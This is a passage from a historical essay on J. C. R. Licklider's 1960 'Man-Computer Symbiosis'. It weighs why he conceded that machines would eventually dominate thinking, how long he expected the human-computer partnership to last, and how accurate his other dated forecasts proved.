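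Licklider's evidence for machine dominance is weakest on formulative thinking, which he particularly wanted computers to help with. Gelernter's program and the General Problem Solver both started with a problem already formulated, as a theorem to prove or an expression to reach. The French astronomer A. Danjon made a similar distinction in the same issue of Computers and Automation. He wrote that a computer would have made it easier for Le Verrier to discover Neptune but would not have spared Einstein the trouble of conceiving relativity. Danjon had no proof that machines would never do what Einstein did, but none of the programs Licklider described in the paper gave much reason to think they would.

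Licklider seems to have known that his evidence was thin, since he regarded programs that search for their own procedures as only demonstrations so far. He hardly needed them to support a conclusion as modest as "entirely possible". He could have argued that the brain is a physical system, that nobody had found anything in it that a machine could not in principle match, and that engineers had no obvious reason to stop at its level. This argument gives no date or method, but it covers formulating problems as well as solving them. His remark about "electronic or chemical" machines suggests that he may have had this argument in mind, although he did not spell it out.

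Machines later made great progress in thinking, mostly by learning from data. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) describes the programs Licklider cited as false starts, in which people wrote knowledge by hand as logic and the computer searched through it using rules. Language models instead learn statistical patterns from trillions of words and pieces of words. Karpathy points out that nobody could have built one in 1960, because computers were far too slow and the digitised text did not exist. So Licklider could be right about where machines were heading even though their progress came from different methods than those used in the programs he relied on.

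Karpathy's description fits the geometry program and the General Problem Solver well, but not everything on Licklider's list. Licklider also cited Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark's 1954 simulation of "self-organizing systems", R. M. Friedberg's "A Learning Machine", and a paper by Oliver Selfridge whose title includes "a paradigm for learning". These were early attempts to make machines improve with experience, and Licklider listed them with the logic programs without saying that they were a different approach.

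Licklider came closer to the method that eventually worked when he discussed speech recognition, at the end of the paper, than in his paragraph on machine dominance. Two or three years before the paper, experts in speech recognition, his own field, had thought they would need another ten or fifteen years of gradual research into sound, language and hearing. By 1960, he reported, quite a few of them felt that sophisticated programs might recognise speech well "even without the aid of much substantive knowledge of speech signals". He used their hunch only to argue that practical speech recognition might be about five years away.

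## Why an advocate of partnership conceded the future to machines

Licklider wanted engineers to spend years building a partnership between people and computers, so it was odd for him to tell them, on the second page of his paper, that computers would eventually manage without people. He could have left out this forecast without changing the hardware and software he went on to ask for.

Licklider may have believed that machines would eventually dominate, or he may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with people who believed it more strongly than he did. As a psychologist who modelled the brain on computers, he may have thought that machines could do everything human minds do. Or he may not have minded much whether machines came to dominate, because his case for building the partnership did not depend on the outcome.

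### Belief

The most direct evidence of Licklider's beliefs is his 1988 interview with Aspray and Norberg. When Norberg asked why he had pushed interactive computing so strongly at the Pentagon, Licklider replied that he was "just a true believer". He had been one of very few people who sat at a console for four or five hours a day, and he had found it compelling.

Aspray then asked whether anybody in the Cambridge computing community had disagreed. Licklider replied that Minsky and McCarthy tended to see interaction as "a neat and convenient thing" for writing AI programs. He himself had expected working with the computer to be "of the essence" during the interval before machines took over. He concluded, "I really believed it".

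The "it" in that last remark most naturally refers to the interval and how people would use it, rather than to machine dominance. Both historians were asking about interactive computing, and Licklider had just called himself a true believer in that. He mentioned machines taking over only as the end of the interval.

Licklider repeated the forecast to two historians in 1988, without being asked and without qualifying it. If he had conceded machine dominance in 1960 only to avoid a dispute, he had no reason to repeat it to people who were not going to argue with him. His memory may have made his earlier views seem neater than they were, but he did not invent the forecast in hindsight, because he gave the same order in his 1960 paper, with partnership first and machine dominance later.

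Licklider also differed from Minsky and McCarthy over the role of the person at the console. A computer that replies in seconds is a great help to somebody writing a chess program, but once the program plays well, he can leave it to play. Licklider expected the person to stay and do much of the important thinking. By his account, he and his friends disagreed about what would happen before machines took over, but he mentioned no disagreement about whether they would.

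These friendships predated the term "artificial intelligence". Minsky attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard as a student in the late 1940s, and the two built electronic devices for experiments on learning. Minsky later listed Licklider as a mentor. In the early 1950s Licklider built a machine that could pick a single word out of a sentence, whoever was speaking. Minsky remembered the word as "watermelon", while the psychologist George Miller, a close colleague of Licklider's, remembered it as "butterfat". At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Licklider also spent time with Oliver Selfridge, who led a group working on pattern recognition.

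Licklider could have been friends with AI researchers without sharing their forecasts. The friendships show only that he knew what the researchers hoped for and had heard it from the people best able to defend it.

His spending at the Pentagon looks like stronger evidence. Of the first nine organisations that his office funded in 1963, four received money for AI:

- Allen Newell's group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology
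- McCarthy's group at Stanford
- Minsky's group at MIT, as part of a larger programme called Project MAC
- the System Development Corporation, for heuristic programming and the theory of computation

Licklider recalled in 1988 that Project MAC had to include artificial intelligence. He also recalled that one official at the Office of Naval Research would fund AI, but that most of the others were afraid to because they could not have defended the decision. So he was not just following the fashion among government funders.

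But all four organisations were also working on time-sharing, and Licklider had a use for AI that did not involve replacing people. According to *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, he did not expect AI to be enough to automate military command, and instead expected its techniques to make interactive computing more flexible. A program that can read rough handwriting, or work out its own steps towards a stated goal, is a better partner as well as a step towards a machine that needs no partner. The funding shows that Licklider took AI seriously, but it is weak evidence of what he expected in the long run, because somebody who thought computers would always remain assistants could have signed the same contracts.

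Licklider also may not have thought his belief through. In *J. C. R. Icarus*, Gardner Campbell complains that Licklider simply assumes that AI will arrive and that thinking will then belong to machines. Campbell finds this hard to reconcile with what Licklider wrote about formulative thinking, in which the person supplies the goals and the meaning. It is unclear whether Licklider expected computers to become better at that too.

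The two passages are consistent, because one describes the partnership and the other describes what comes after it. But Campbell is right that Licklider was making an assumption. Licklider would probably have given a reason for it if it had been a firm and considered conviction.

Thierry Bardini, who has written a history of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's work, argues that Licklider saw machine thinking that surpassed human direction, and became independent of it, as a basic stage in human evolution. One paragraph is weak evidence for such a grand belief. Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, but he did not write about evolution in the 1960 paper.

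### Avoiding an argument

Licklider explained the concession in the same sentence, saying it seemed "worthwhile to avoid argument". Taken literally, this gives his reason for conceding the point but doesn't show whether he agreed with it.

Drawing on Licklider's unpublished papers, the historian Chigusa Ishikawa Kita argues that he used the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" to express his opposition to full automation. Engineers who designed large systems around 1960 often treated automation as the goal. Licklider was trying to reverse this trend, and he needed the Air Force to pay for the alternative.

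Licklider's oral report to the Air Force in November 1958 supports her account. Speaking for a committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems, he opened with a parody of popular science fiction in which the President presses a golden button, wheels whirr, lights flash, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. Licklider then told the Air Force not to expect complete automation any time soon in processing intelligence, planning missions or controlling battles. He said machines that could do much militarily significant thinking alone were 10 to 20 years away, so people would remain in the systems and somebody had to study how they and the computers would communicate.

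Licklider told the Air Force that machines could not plan missions soon enough for it to base its own plans on them. He did not say that they never would, or that it would be wrong to let them. Kita's biographical entry describes him as sceptical about an "early realization" of complete automation. That position is narrower than opposition to automation as such, and someone who held it could sincerely expect machines to take over later.

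In April 1961, two and a half years after the oral report, Licklider drafted a report called "The Cerebral Frontier" for a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. He was writing for a committee on artificial intelligence, bionics (copying the methods of living things in machines) and man-computer symbiosis. Kita describes the three fields as competing and says Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical.

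If Licklider was competing with AI researchers, he was generous about it. By Kita's account, he admitted that the two fields overlapped and recommended that the Air Force fund AI as well as symbiosis, because "intelligent and dedicated young research workers" were eager to do the work. Kita takes these to be Minsky, McCarthy and others who had helped him at BBN, several of whom had been on his payroll.

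The 1961 draft also came more than a year after the paper, so it can't show directly what worried Licklider when he wrote the concession, but it does suggest what tactics would have made sense. An official with a research budget has to decide what to support this year. Licklider could have a calmer discussion, and lose very little, by conceding to AI the distant future, which nobody was funding yet, and asking for money for the years before it.

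The concession carried some risk. Licklider's readers were human-factors specialists, and he was telling them that people would eventually have no part in the most interesting work. An official could also have asked why the Air Force should pay to develop a partnership that would become obsolete. Licklider therefore had to say that the interim would be long, and he did so in the next sentence.

Later relations between artificial intelligence (AI) and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, make it easy to exaggerate the rivalry of 1960. Grudin had worked as an HCI specialist inside AI groups and was puzzled that the two fields had stayed apart for half a century. Part of his explanation in *AI and HCI* (2009) is that AI researchers pursued a very ambitious long-term vision that needed expensive systems, while HCI researchers worked on shorter time-scales to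 improve hardware that many people used. The two groups ended up competing for resources.

From 1962 Licklider funded research on both AI and human-computer partnership, often at the same institution, so he had less need than most of his successors to treat AI as a rival.

Licklider said he wanted to avoid an argument, so that was certainly one of his motives. None of these documents supports the stronger claim that he privately thought what he conceded was false. The best evidence for that claim would be a paper or letter in which, away from the enthusiasts, he dismissed the idea of machine dominance. The closest thing to such a private setting is the 1988 interview, where he repeated that idea.

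### "(Other) enthusiasts"

In his concession, Licklider wrote that he wanted to avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". The word "other" suggests that he counted himself among them. Both the word and its brackets are in the original printing of his paper, so no later editor added them.

Kita takes "other" to mean AI enthusiasts other than the researchers who had written the theorem provers and chess programs Licklider had just cited. On her reading, he was avoiding an argument with these other enthusiasts, and the sentence does not place him in either group.

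Licklider wanted to avoid an argument with "other enthusiasts." The plainer reading is that he meant enthusiasts other than himself, which makes him an enthusiast too. Similarly, a doctor who says she does not want to argue with other doctors implies that she is a doctor.

Kita's reading is grammatically possible, since Licklider had named Newell, Simon and Shaw in the sentence before. But it implies that he made the concession to avoid argument with everybody except them, which would be strange, because Newell and Simon were among the people most likely to argue with him about how far machines would go. The brackets also count slightly against her reading, since Licklider had no obvious reason to put "other" in brackets if it separated the cited researchers from the rest. The word works well as an aside about himself. After a page explaining why full automation is not the immediate goal,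 he briefly reminds the reader that he likes artificial intelligence too.

Licklider's conduct, as Kita reports it, makes him look very much like an AI enthusiast. In his 1957 proposal for a "Truly SAGE System", he recommended exploring artificial intelligence and saw little reason to confine people or machines to the jobs they started with. In 1961 he asked the Air Force to fund AI, and by 1963 he was funding it himself.

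If the plainer reading is right, Licklider is conceding to friends with whom he already largely agrees. He grants the part of their forecast that he finds plausible so that they will stop talking about it and let him describe what to build in the meantime. On Kita's reading, he is more of an outsider placating a noisy group, which strengthens the case that the concession was purely tactical.

The word is not conclusive, though, because a person can be enthusiastic about AI research without expecting machines to end up doing most thinking better than people. Even if Kita is right about the word, Licklider still wrote, in his own voice and before he mentioned any argument, that it was "entirely possible" for machines to outdo the brain in most of its functions.

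### The brain as a computing device

Licklider's own research gave him a reason to think machine dominance was possible. He attended Wiener's weekly discussions, and in March 1950 he spoke about his work on distorted speech as a guest at one of the Macy conferences, the main American meetings on cybernetics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, spoke after him.

He took more from cybernetics than its company. Fano regards a 1951 theory of how people perceive pitch as the most important result of Licklider's research at MIT, and Licklider built it on a mathematical tool of Wiener's called autocorrelation. It finds out how often a signal repeats itself, in three operations:

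1. Delay a copy of the sound by a short time.
2. Multiply the copy by the original, moment by moment.
3. Average the results.

Suppose a pure tone repeats 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, the copy's peaks and troughs line up with those of the original. The product of two positive or two negative numbers is positive, so the average product is large. With a delay of 2.5 milliseconds, peaks line up with troughs and the average is negative. With 1.25 milliseconds, the positive and negative products cancel out. The shortest delay that brings the average back to its maximum is therefore the time the tone takes to repeat, which gives its pitch.

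Licklider noticed that the nervous system could carry out all three operations, at least approximately, while the sound was still arriving. In his theory, people heard pitch partly through nerves doing this calculation. He later extended the theory to hearing with two ears, using a similar comparison between two different signals.

A machine can also delay, multiply and average. If the brain does this when it hears a pitch, a machine that does the same thing performs the same function rather than just imitating its outward effects. A scientist who has explained one mental ability in this way would naturally wonder which others could not be explained like this.

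Licklider was interested in learning as well as hearing. The psychologist Donald Hebb thanked him for detailed criticism of much of the manuscript of *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), which set out a theory of how connections between brain cells change with experience. In 1952 Licklider gave a talk on Hebb's theory that inspired Nathaniel Rochester's group at IBM to simulate a network of nerve cells on a computer.

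By the late 1950s Licklider was using computers for his own models. He was attracted to this work by the need for new ways to simulate what the brain does, according to Rheingold (1985), who drew on Licklider's recollections.

In his 1960 paper, Licklider described people and computers in the same engineering vocabulary, calling people "noisy, narrow-band devices." The differences he listed between them were differences of design. He did not mention a soul, understanding, or anything else that people have and machines must lack.

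Licklider could concede the future to machines even though he called the differences between humans and computers "genotypic", a word from genetics that suggests they are built in. He had just warned that generalising about computers was hazardous because their capabilities were growing almost daily, and his concession was not limited to digital computers.

The weakness of this explanation is that Licklider does not argue from brain models to machine dominance in any of these documents. He had modelled hearing, which is a long way from modelling how someone chooses a research topic, and he was careful about what models could do. Fano reports that in 1961 Licklider described a model as a tentative and oversimplified representation of reality. His example was a model of how music and noise in a patient's earphones could suppress the pain of dental work, and even that took him a great deal of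 time to get right. Such an experience could lead someone to expect that machines would one day match the brain, or equally that they would need several centuries to do so.

So his psychology explains why he saw no obstacle in principle. But a person can think something is possible without expecting it to happen, so it does not explain why he expected anyone to succeed.

### Whether the ending mattered

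Licklider was far more excited about the interim than about what might follow it. He told Rheingold that working with his first interactive computer had been "a kind of religious conversion". Rheingold writes that the young AI researchers Licklider knew talked about a vaguely distant future in which machines would surpass people, while Licklider was more concerned with what people and computers could do together in the shorter term. He wanted an intelligent assistant for his own work.

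His other remarks support this. The biography *Joseph C. R. Licklider* quotes him as having a little picture in his mind of getting "people and computers really thinking together". In a 1962 publication that Campbell quotes, he wondered what would happen to a creative brain that could think creatively all the time, and hoped that interactive computers would provide "our first look at unfettered thought". He was curious about what human thought would be like without the clerical work, so he was probably not looking forward mainly to machine thought.

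In a passage quoted in *Reading Notes*, Licklider's biographer, M. Mitchell Waldrop, describes Licklider's whole later career as a thirty-year effort to eliminate drudgery so that people could use their full creative powers. Kirkus Reviews, summarising the same biography, says that for Licklider the glory of the computer lay in joining its algorithmic talents to human intuition rather than in automating bureaucracies.

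Licklider never wrote out an argument that the ending does not matter, but his paragraph suggests one:

1. For a fairly long time, people and computers working together will make the main intellectual advances.
2. Those advances will be worth much more than the cost of developing the partnership.
3. Whatever happens afterwards will not cancel their value.
4. Therefore, engineers should develop the partnership, whoever does the thinking afterwards.

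The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. It also explains why Licklider could so calmly concede that machines would eventually dominate. If he was wrong and the partnership lasted forever, his case for it would be stronger.

In 1965 Ivan Sutherland, the computer scientist Licklider chose to succeed him at the Pentagon, described a case that tests the second premise. He imagined a laboratory where a mathematician and a computer together prove theorems that the mathematician could not prove alone. If AI researchers then built a machine that proved new theorems by itself, he said, the laboratory would become useless.

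The laboratory would be useless once a theorem-proving machine arrived, but the theorems it had already produced would still be proved. Sutherland's example is a problem for Licklider only if the machine arrives before the laboratory has paid for itself. At the short end of his range, Licklider allowed about five years to develop the partnership and ten to use it, which is a reasonable return if the advances are as important as he expected. If the machine arrived in year six, the Air Force would have wasted most of its money. The argument therefore works only if the interim outlasts the development work by a fair margin, though it doesn't have to last for centuries.

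The third premise is less secure, because the partnership could affect what came after it. By Licklider's account, his friends Minsky and McCarthy wanted interactive computers because these made AI programs easier to write. Every improvement Licklider funded would help people think and also help them build machines that could think without them. Developing the partnership was therefore likely to end it sooner.

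Anyone who thought that the end of the partnership would be bad would have reason to go slowly, or at least to find out more about the ending before hurrying towards it. Licklider did not raise this concern. He may have thought that machines doing the leading intellectual work would be a good thing, or that it was too remote to be worth worrying about.

Licklider was interested in where AI was going and had followed the field since before it had a name. He did not need to settle its future before asking for a better computer, so his argument is no evidence of whether he believed the forecast. Similarly, a doctor can recommend exercise whether or not he expects a cure for heart disease in thirty years, and may still have a firm opinion about the cure.

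### How the explanations fit together

These explanations can all be true at once, except in their extreme forms. Licklider can't have sincerely expected machine dominance and also have conceded it as a convenient falsehood. Nor can he have been indifferent to AI in general, since he recommended it to the Air Force and funded it at four institutions.

The two explanations also seem to account for different parts of the paragraph. Licklider's belief went about as far as "entirely possible", which is easy to understand given his work on the brain. His wish to avoid an argument explains why he went further a few lines later and conceded dominance to machines outright. He could concede it because everything he wanted to build would be useful in the meantime.

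Of these explanations, the best supported is that Licklider did believe the forecast, but loosely, and that his case for partnership did not depend on it. He put the belief in print in 1960, apparently counted himself among the enthusiasts, and described the same sequence in 1988. This judgement would change if a letter turned up from around 1960 in which he told a colleague that machine dominance was nonsense. The influence of his psychology is plausible, but it is an inference from the rest of his career. Although he was well informed, his concession is poor evidence that machines would come to dominate thinking, because he held the belief loosely and did not think he needed to win the point.

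## How long the interim was supposed to last

Licklider's case for partnership depended on people having enough years to use it before machines could manage without them. He put this period at about 15 years, after five years of development, based on a study group's estimate that machines would reach that point in 1980. He did not name the group, and his paper's 27 references include none of its work.

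### The study group

Licklider had probably belonged to the group himself. In 1957 and 1958 the National Academy of Sciences held a large summer study for the Air Force at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* lists it among the military studies he joined. In November 1958, in an oral report to the Air Force that came out of this study, he said that machines alone would need another 10 to 20 years before they could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance". He used the same words in 1960 for the study group's estimate. The dates also fit, because 20 years from 1958 is 1978, which he could easily have rounded to 1980.

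This is an inference, since Licklider's paper does not say which group he meant. But it would be quite a coincidence if a second group had looked at the Air Force's future and reached the same conclusion in the same words.

According to Gorn (1988), in *Harnessing the Genie*, an official history of Air Force forecasting, the Woods Hole study was meant to reconcile widely differing technology forecasts from six internal panels. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's research and development, had requested those forecasts and wanted outside scientists to resolve the differences. The aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán directed the study, and more than 300 people contributed over the two summers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Air Force scrapped the first summer's report and asked for another that took account of space. The contract for the second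 summer called for a final report covering 1958 to 1978.

The far end of Licklider's 10 to 20 years is also the last year the scientists had to cover. They may have stopped at 20 years because their contract required no more, rather than because of anything they knew about artificial intelligence.

The study's summary report, which the Air Force classified, would be the best check on this. Gorn draws on it to describe recommendations about missiles, aircraft, engines, electronics, materials and weapons, but he does not mention thinking machines. The panels he lists include one on psychological and social sciences but none on computers. The estimate therefore probably came from the committee Licklider spoke for, and perhaps from only a few of its members.

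A reader in 1960 would have taken the date as the view of independent experts. If the inference is right, Licklider was at least partly quoting himself, so the study group adds little support to his own opinion, though the estimate could still be correct.

The study's other forecasts had a mixed record. Its scientists listed manned flight to the Moon among the prospects for the 1970s and beyond, but astronauts landed there in 1969. They also thought nuclear rockets were well worth developing, but none had flown by 1978. The study left von Kármán doubting that large committees produce good ideas.

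Licklider also left out the early end of the 1958 estimate, which was 1968. If machines had reached the forecast level then, and engineers had needed until 1965 to develop the partnership, people would have had only three years to use it, which is hardly a "fairly long interim". He may have doubted the early date by 1960, or he may have kept only the date that suited his argument.

### Ten, fifteen or 500 years

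Licklider suggested 15 years of use, but added at once that the figure might be 10 or 500. If the partnership was ready in 1965, it would end in 1975 after 10 years of use, in 1980 after 15, or in 2465 after 500.

The range is very lopsided, since 10 years is 5 below the estimate of 15, while 500 is 485 above it. It gives almost no information about probability, because the longest interim is fifty times the shortest and Licklider did not say which was more likely. Nobody in 1960 had a method that could distinguish 500 years from 300, so he presumably picked a number large enough to show that he did not know how long the interim would last, though he was confident there would be one.

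Kita reads the 500 as the number of years usable AI might take to arrive, which is nearly right. Licklider was counting years of using the partnership, starting in 1965, but only a very long delay in AI could stretch them to 500. She leaves out the 10, which makes him sound more sceptical about AI than he was. He allowed that AI might arrive a little sooner than the study group expected, as well as much later.

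The 10 could also mean that engineers would take ten years to develop the partnership instead of five, with machines that could think on their own still arriving in 1980. Licklider did not say which explanation he had in mind, and the difference affects whether the partnership was worth building.

Other people gave much narrower ranges at the time. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI forecasts, quotes Licklider's passage as more conservative than the famous ones. Another of his examples is the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

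Good's middle date is almost the same as the study group's, so the main difference is that Licklider admitted to knowing much less. Good soon had to revise his dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the most difficult problems of science by about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Later opinion in the field was closer to Licklider's. In 1977 a journalist quoted McCarthy as saying that AI would take "five to 500 years", which is practically Licklider's range. McCarthy's reason was that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs first, and nobody can schedule those. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, also in Muehlhauser's collection, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than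 50 years.

### Two end points

Licklider conceded that machines would one day do most thinking better than people. The study group had estimated when machines alone could do "much" thinking or problem solving of military significance. That is a far weaker condition, because "much" is less than "most", only military problems count, and the machines have to work without people but not better than them.

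A computer that scheduled all of the Air Force's supply flights without help might well satisfy the study group's condition, because it would be doing a good deal of problem solving of military significance. But it might do the job no better than a competent staff officer, and it would contribute nothing to physics. A machine that dominated thinking would certainly meet the study group's weaker condition, so that condition had to be met before machine dominance or at the same time. Licklider did not estimate the gap between the two.

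The weaker condition is also hard to test. SAGE's computers were calculating interceptor courses in 1958, and if that was enough, machines had met the condition before Licklider wrote his paper. If the study group meant something like planning a campaign, 1980 was much too early. Muehlhauser quotes the AI historian Daniel Crevier, who judged that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than a decade earlier.

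By the early 1980s, engineers had expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. A program called R1 configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, the firm that had made Licklider's PDP-1. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year, but it could do only that one job and was nowhere near dominating thought.

Licklider described the interim as the time when people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. They could go on doing so for decades after machines had taken over much of the Air Force's problem solving. On that reading, if the study group was right, his 15 years was a minimum for the interim. This would also explain why he wrote "distant future" a few lines before a date only 20 years away.

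But Licklider subtracted as if the partnership would end in 1980. He may have run the two events together without noticing. Or he may have deliberately made an unfavourable assumption, that the partnership would be useless after 1980, to show that this still left 15 good years. The second explanation is kinder to him. It also fits a paper largely funded by the Air Force, which would care most about military problems. His paragraph is too short to show which explanation is right.

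### When the partnership is worth building

Licklider put no monetary value on the partnership, but invented figures can show how much the length of the interim matters. Suppose the partnership costs 10 million dollars a year to develop for five years, and is then worth 8 million dollars a year until machines make it useless. The total cost is 50 million dollars, so the partnership pays for itself after six and a quarter years of use (50 ÷ 8). If the interim is shorter than that, the partnership is not worth building.

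A planner would normally also value future money less than money today. The last column of this table discounts both costs and benefits at 5 per cent a year, which raises the break-even point to a little under nine years.

| Years of use | Machines arrive | Gain or loss (millions of dollars) | Gain or loss, discounted at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1968 | −26 | −26 |
| 10 | 1975 | +30 | +5 |
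| 15 | 1980 | +70 | +22 |
| 500 | 2465 | +3,950 | +82 |

With discounting, a 500-year interim is worth less than four times as much as a 15-year one, because benefits centuries away count for little today. Licklider's range is therefore less careless than it looks. An official deciding in 1960 whether to build the partnership did not need to know how long the interim would last, since it was worth building either way.

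The short end needed much more care, because the three years of use implied by the near end of the 1958 estimate would have lost about half the money. The result also depends on the yearly benefit. If the partnership were worth only 4 million dollars a year, it would take twelve and a half years to break even, without discounting. A 15-year interim would then gain 10 million dollars, and a 10-year one would lose 10 million. Licklider treated the difference between 10 and 15 years as if it hardly mattered.

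Delays in development are even worse than machines arriving early. Take the earlier benefit of 8 million dollars a year, without discounting. If the partnership is ready in 1965 and machines arrive in 1975, people get ten years of use and a net gain of 30 million dollars. If the partnership is not ready until 1970 and machines arrive in 1980, people still get ten years of use, but they spend 100 million dollars on ten years of development to get 80 million back. Licklider's argument therefore relied on his estimate of five years for development at least as much as on the study group's estimate of 1980 for the machines' arrival.

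The example is harsh on Licklider in treating the partnership as worthless until it is complete and worthless again once machines dominate. Time-sharing helped programmers long before full symbiosis existed, and the partnership would probably lose its value gradually, as machines took over one kind of problem after another. A shorter interim would therefore be enough to justify the cost.

### His other dated forecasts

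Licklider made several other dated forecasts, which give some idea of how reliable his timing was. Speech recognition should have been his best subject, since he had spent years measuring how people understand distorted speech. He thought a true partnership would need a machine that recognised about 2,000 words, half basic English and half technical terms. He reported that several organisations would happily undertake to develop one in five years, provided people spoke clearly and without an unusual accent. Researchers had already built machines that recognised spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy.

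The five-year estimate was far too short. In 1976 Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon University system that was one of the best of its time, recognised about a thousand words. IBM's Tangora recognised well over 2,000 in the mid-1980s, but its users had to pause between words. Reaching 2,000 words therefore took roughly 25 years. Even the older estimate of ten to fifteen years, which Licklider thought computers had made obsolete, was too short.

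Licklider's forecast for "thinking centers" was more accurate. In 1960 he expected them in 10 or 15 years, between 1970 and 1975. The Advanced Research Projects Agency started its computer network in 1969, and in 1971 the US National Library of Medicine opened MEDLINE, which let people search references to medical articles from a distant terminal. MEDLINE was close to the library Licklider had in mind, in which computers would store references and numerical results while books remained in use. But the network and MEDLINE were separate services with few users, and nobody had combined them into the single centre he described.

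Licklider had also helped make this forecast come true. His office at the Pentagon paid for several of the time-sharing systems that a network could connect, and his successors there built the network. It is easier to predict when something will happen if you are funding it, so this success is weaker evidence about his judgement than his failure with speech.

The five years Licklider allowed for developing symbiosis ended in 1965, the year he published *Libraries of the Future*, a book on how computers might change libraries. In it he wrote that progress would for a time have to be "largely conceptual or demonstrational", because existing computers could not usefully process a whole field's literature. He described his group's program, Symbiont, as a small step. These remarks suggest he did not think the development work was nearly done, though they are not quite an admission that symbiosis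 was late, because organising all recorded knowledge was a bigger job than helping one scientist to think.

The same book contains a much better forecast. Licklider assumed that the largest fast computer memories would keep doubling in size every two years, and calculated that in 1985 one memory could hold all the solid literature of a scientific subfield, about a billion characters. The Cray-2 supercomputer, released in 1985, had room for about two billion characters.

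Computer memory was growing so quickly that a manufacturer's new product made his text out of date before he could publish it. He added a footnote about the product and included what he called "a modern maxim": people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. The wording suggests that he was repeating an existing saying. The maxim fits computer memory fairly well, but not speech recognition, where he and his colleagues badly overestimated what they could do in five years.

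The difference is that engineers already knew how to make memories and only had to improve them, but nobody yet knew how to make a machine recognise ordinary speech or think. Two pages after his memory forecast, Licklider wrote that "possibly in ten years and probably within twenty" people would be able to tell machines to "mull over" a subfield and organise it for them, though people would first have to define what "mulling" should mean. By 1985 a computer could hold the literature of a subfield, as he had calculated, but no program could mull it over. The 1980 estimate depended on solving the same sort of problem, so his success with memory is little reason to trust it.

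## How stable the partnership was expected to be

Licklider expected the computer to take on more of the work as it improved during the interim, and several phrases in the 1960 paper allow for this. Some of his contemporaries thought harder than he did about how the partnership would end, and they disagreed about what people would do afterwards.

### Jobs with a time limit

In the body of the paper, Licklider wrote that people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "at least in the early years". He left that qualification out of the summary, so someone who reads only the summary could think he expected the arrangement to last.

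"Man-Computer Symbiosis" says that men will "set the goals and supply the motivations, of course ..." The last phrase may concede very little. The General Problem Solver was already setting its own subgoals in 1959, and Licklider could have meant that computers would do more of that. But he put "motivations" in the same sentence, and no program of the time had any. Although "of course" makes the sentence sound like an aside, it puts a time limit on the job that most people would expect to keep longest.

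Other human jobs would shrink as the computer became more skilful. Licklider wanted the computer to do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching "as it profitably can", but to remain secondary in those areas. These aims were compatible only while people were better at the work. If a scientist found 70 of the 100 articles relevant to a problem and the computer found 90, it would work better to let the computer lead, and the scientist would become secondary.

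Licklider also expected computers "in due course" to devise and simplify their own procedures for reaching stated goals, within loose limits that people had set. He called the implications far-reaching but did not say what they were. One is surely that people could get a problem solved without knowing how to solve it, as long as they could state what they wanted and recognise it when they saw it.

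Licklider did not say how long people would go on proposing hypotheses, defining criteria and judging results. This omission does not show that he thought they always would. He had granted that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking, and they could hardly do so if they depended on people to judge their ideas.

### A better partner needs less help

In his 1957 manuscript "The Truly SAGE System", Licklider had already given a reason for letting jobs move between people and machines. He saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to the zone that first seemed to belong to each. He thought engineers could connect the two much more easily if they developed the machine partly "in man's image", and he recommended research on artificial intelligence for that purpose. He also expected this research and the study of human thinking to help each other.

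In 1957 Licklider wanted machines to have some human abilities because that would make them better partners. But each such ability would reduce the "dissimilarity (and therefore potential supplementation)" on which he based his case for partnership in his 1960 paper. Yet later in that paper he called the dissimilarity between human and computer languages perhaps the most serious obstacle to true symbiosis.

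Engineers could remove some of this obstacle without changing the person's share of the work. For example, if a scientist sketches a rough table on a screen and the computer straightens the lines, it has only relieved him of a chore. But Licklider also wanted people to be able to give a computer a goal and let it find the steps, which requires the computer to have a skill that the person used to contribute.

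His later work went further in this direction. In a 1968 paper with Robert Taylor, Licklider described a program called OLIVER, named after Oliver Selfridge. It would take notes when told to, and keep track of what its owner did, read and bought. It would also know who his friends were, and who and what was important to him. OLIVER would need to be fairly good at recognising what was relevant, a task in which Licklider had given people the lead in 1960.

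The figures from Licklider's diary show why people would keep handing over work. If a computer does all the preparation for a 100-hour task, 15 hours of the person's own thinking remain, and faster plotting or searching can't shorten them. If the computer learns to do 10 of those hours, the task takes 5 hours, a third as long as before. If it learns to do 4 of the last 5, the task takes one hour, a fifth as long again. Each hour of thinking the person gives up brings a larger proportional gain than the one before, so the temptation to give up more grows.

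The scientist in this example only wants to finish sooner, and nobody is trying to replace him. He may prefer to do the thinking himself, or care more about the quality of the answer than about the time it takes. He may also use the hours he saves to work on harder problems that the computer cannot yet help with, just as engineers still had work to do after they stopped doing long division. The partnership could last a long time if people kept moving on to new work. But it would have to be work that people do better than computers, and Licklider's concession implies that they would eventually run short of it.

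### Sutherland's mathematical laboratory

The study behind the founding of Licklider's Pentagon office, completed in 1961, treated automated command and control as the ultimate goal. It found that people commonly overrated what computers could already do, and it predicted that military staff would remain the dominant processors of information for the time being. The office's founders therefore also saw partnership as a stage on the way to automation.

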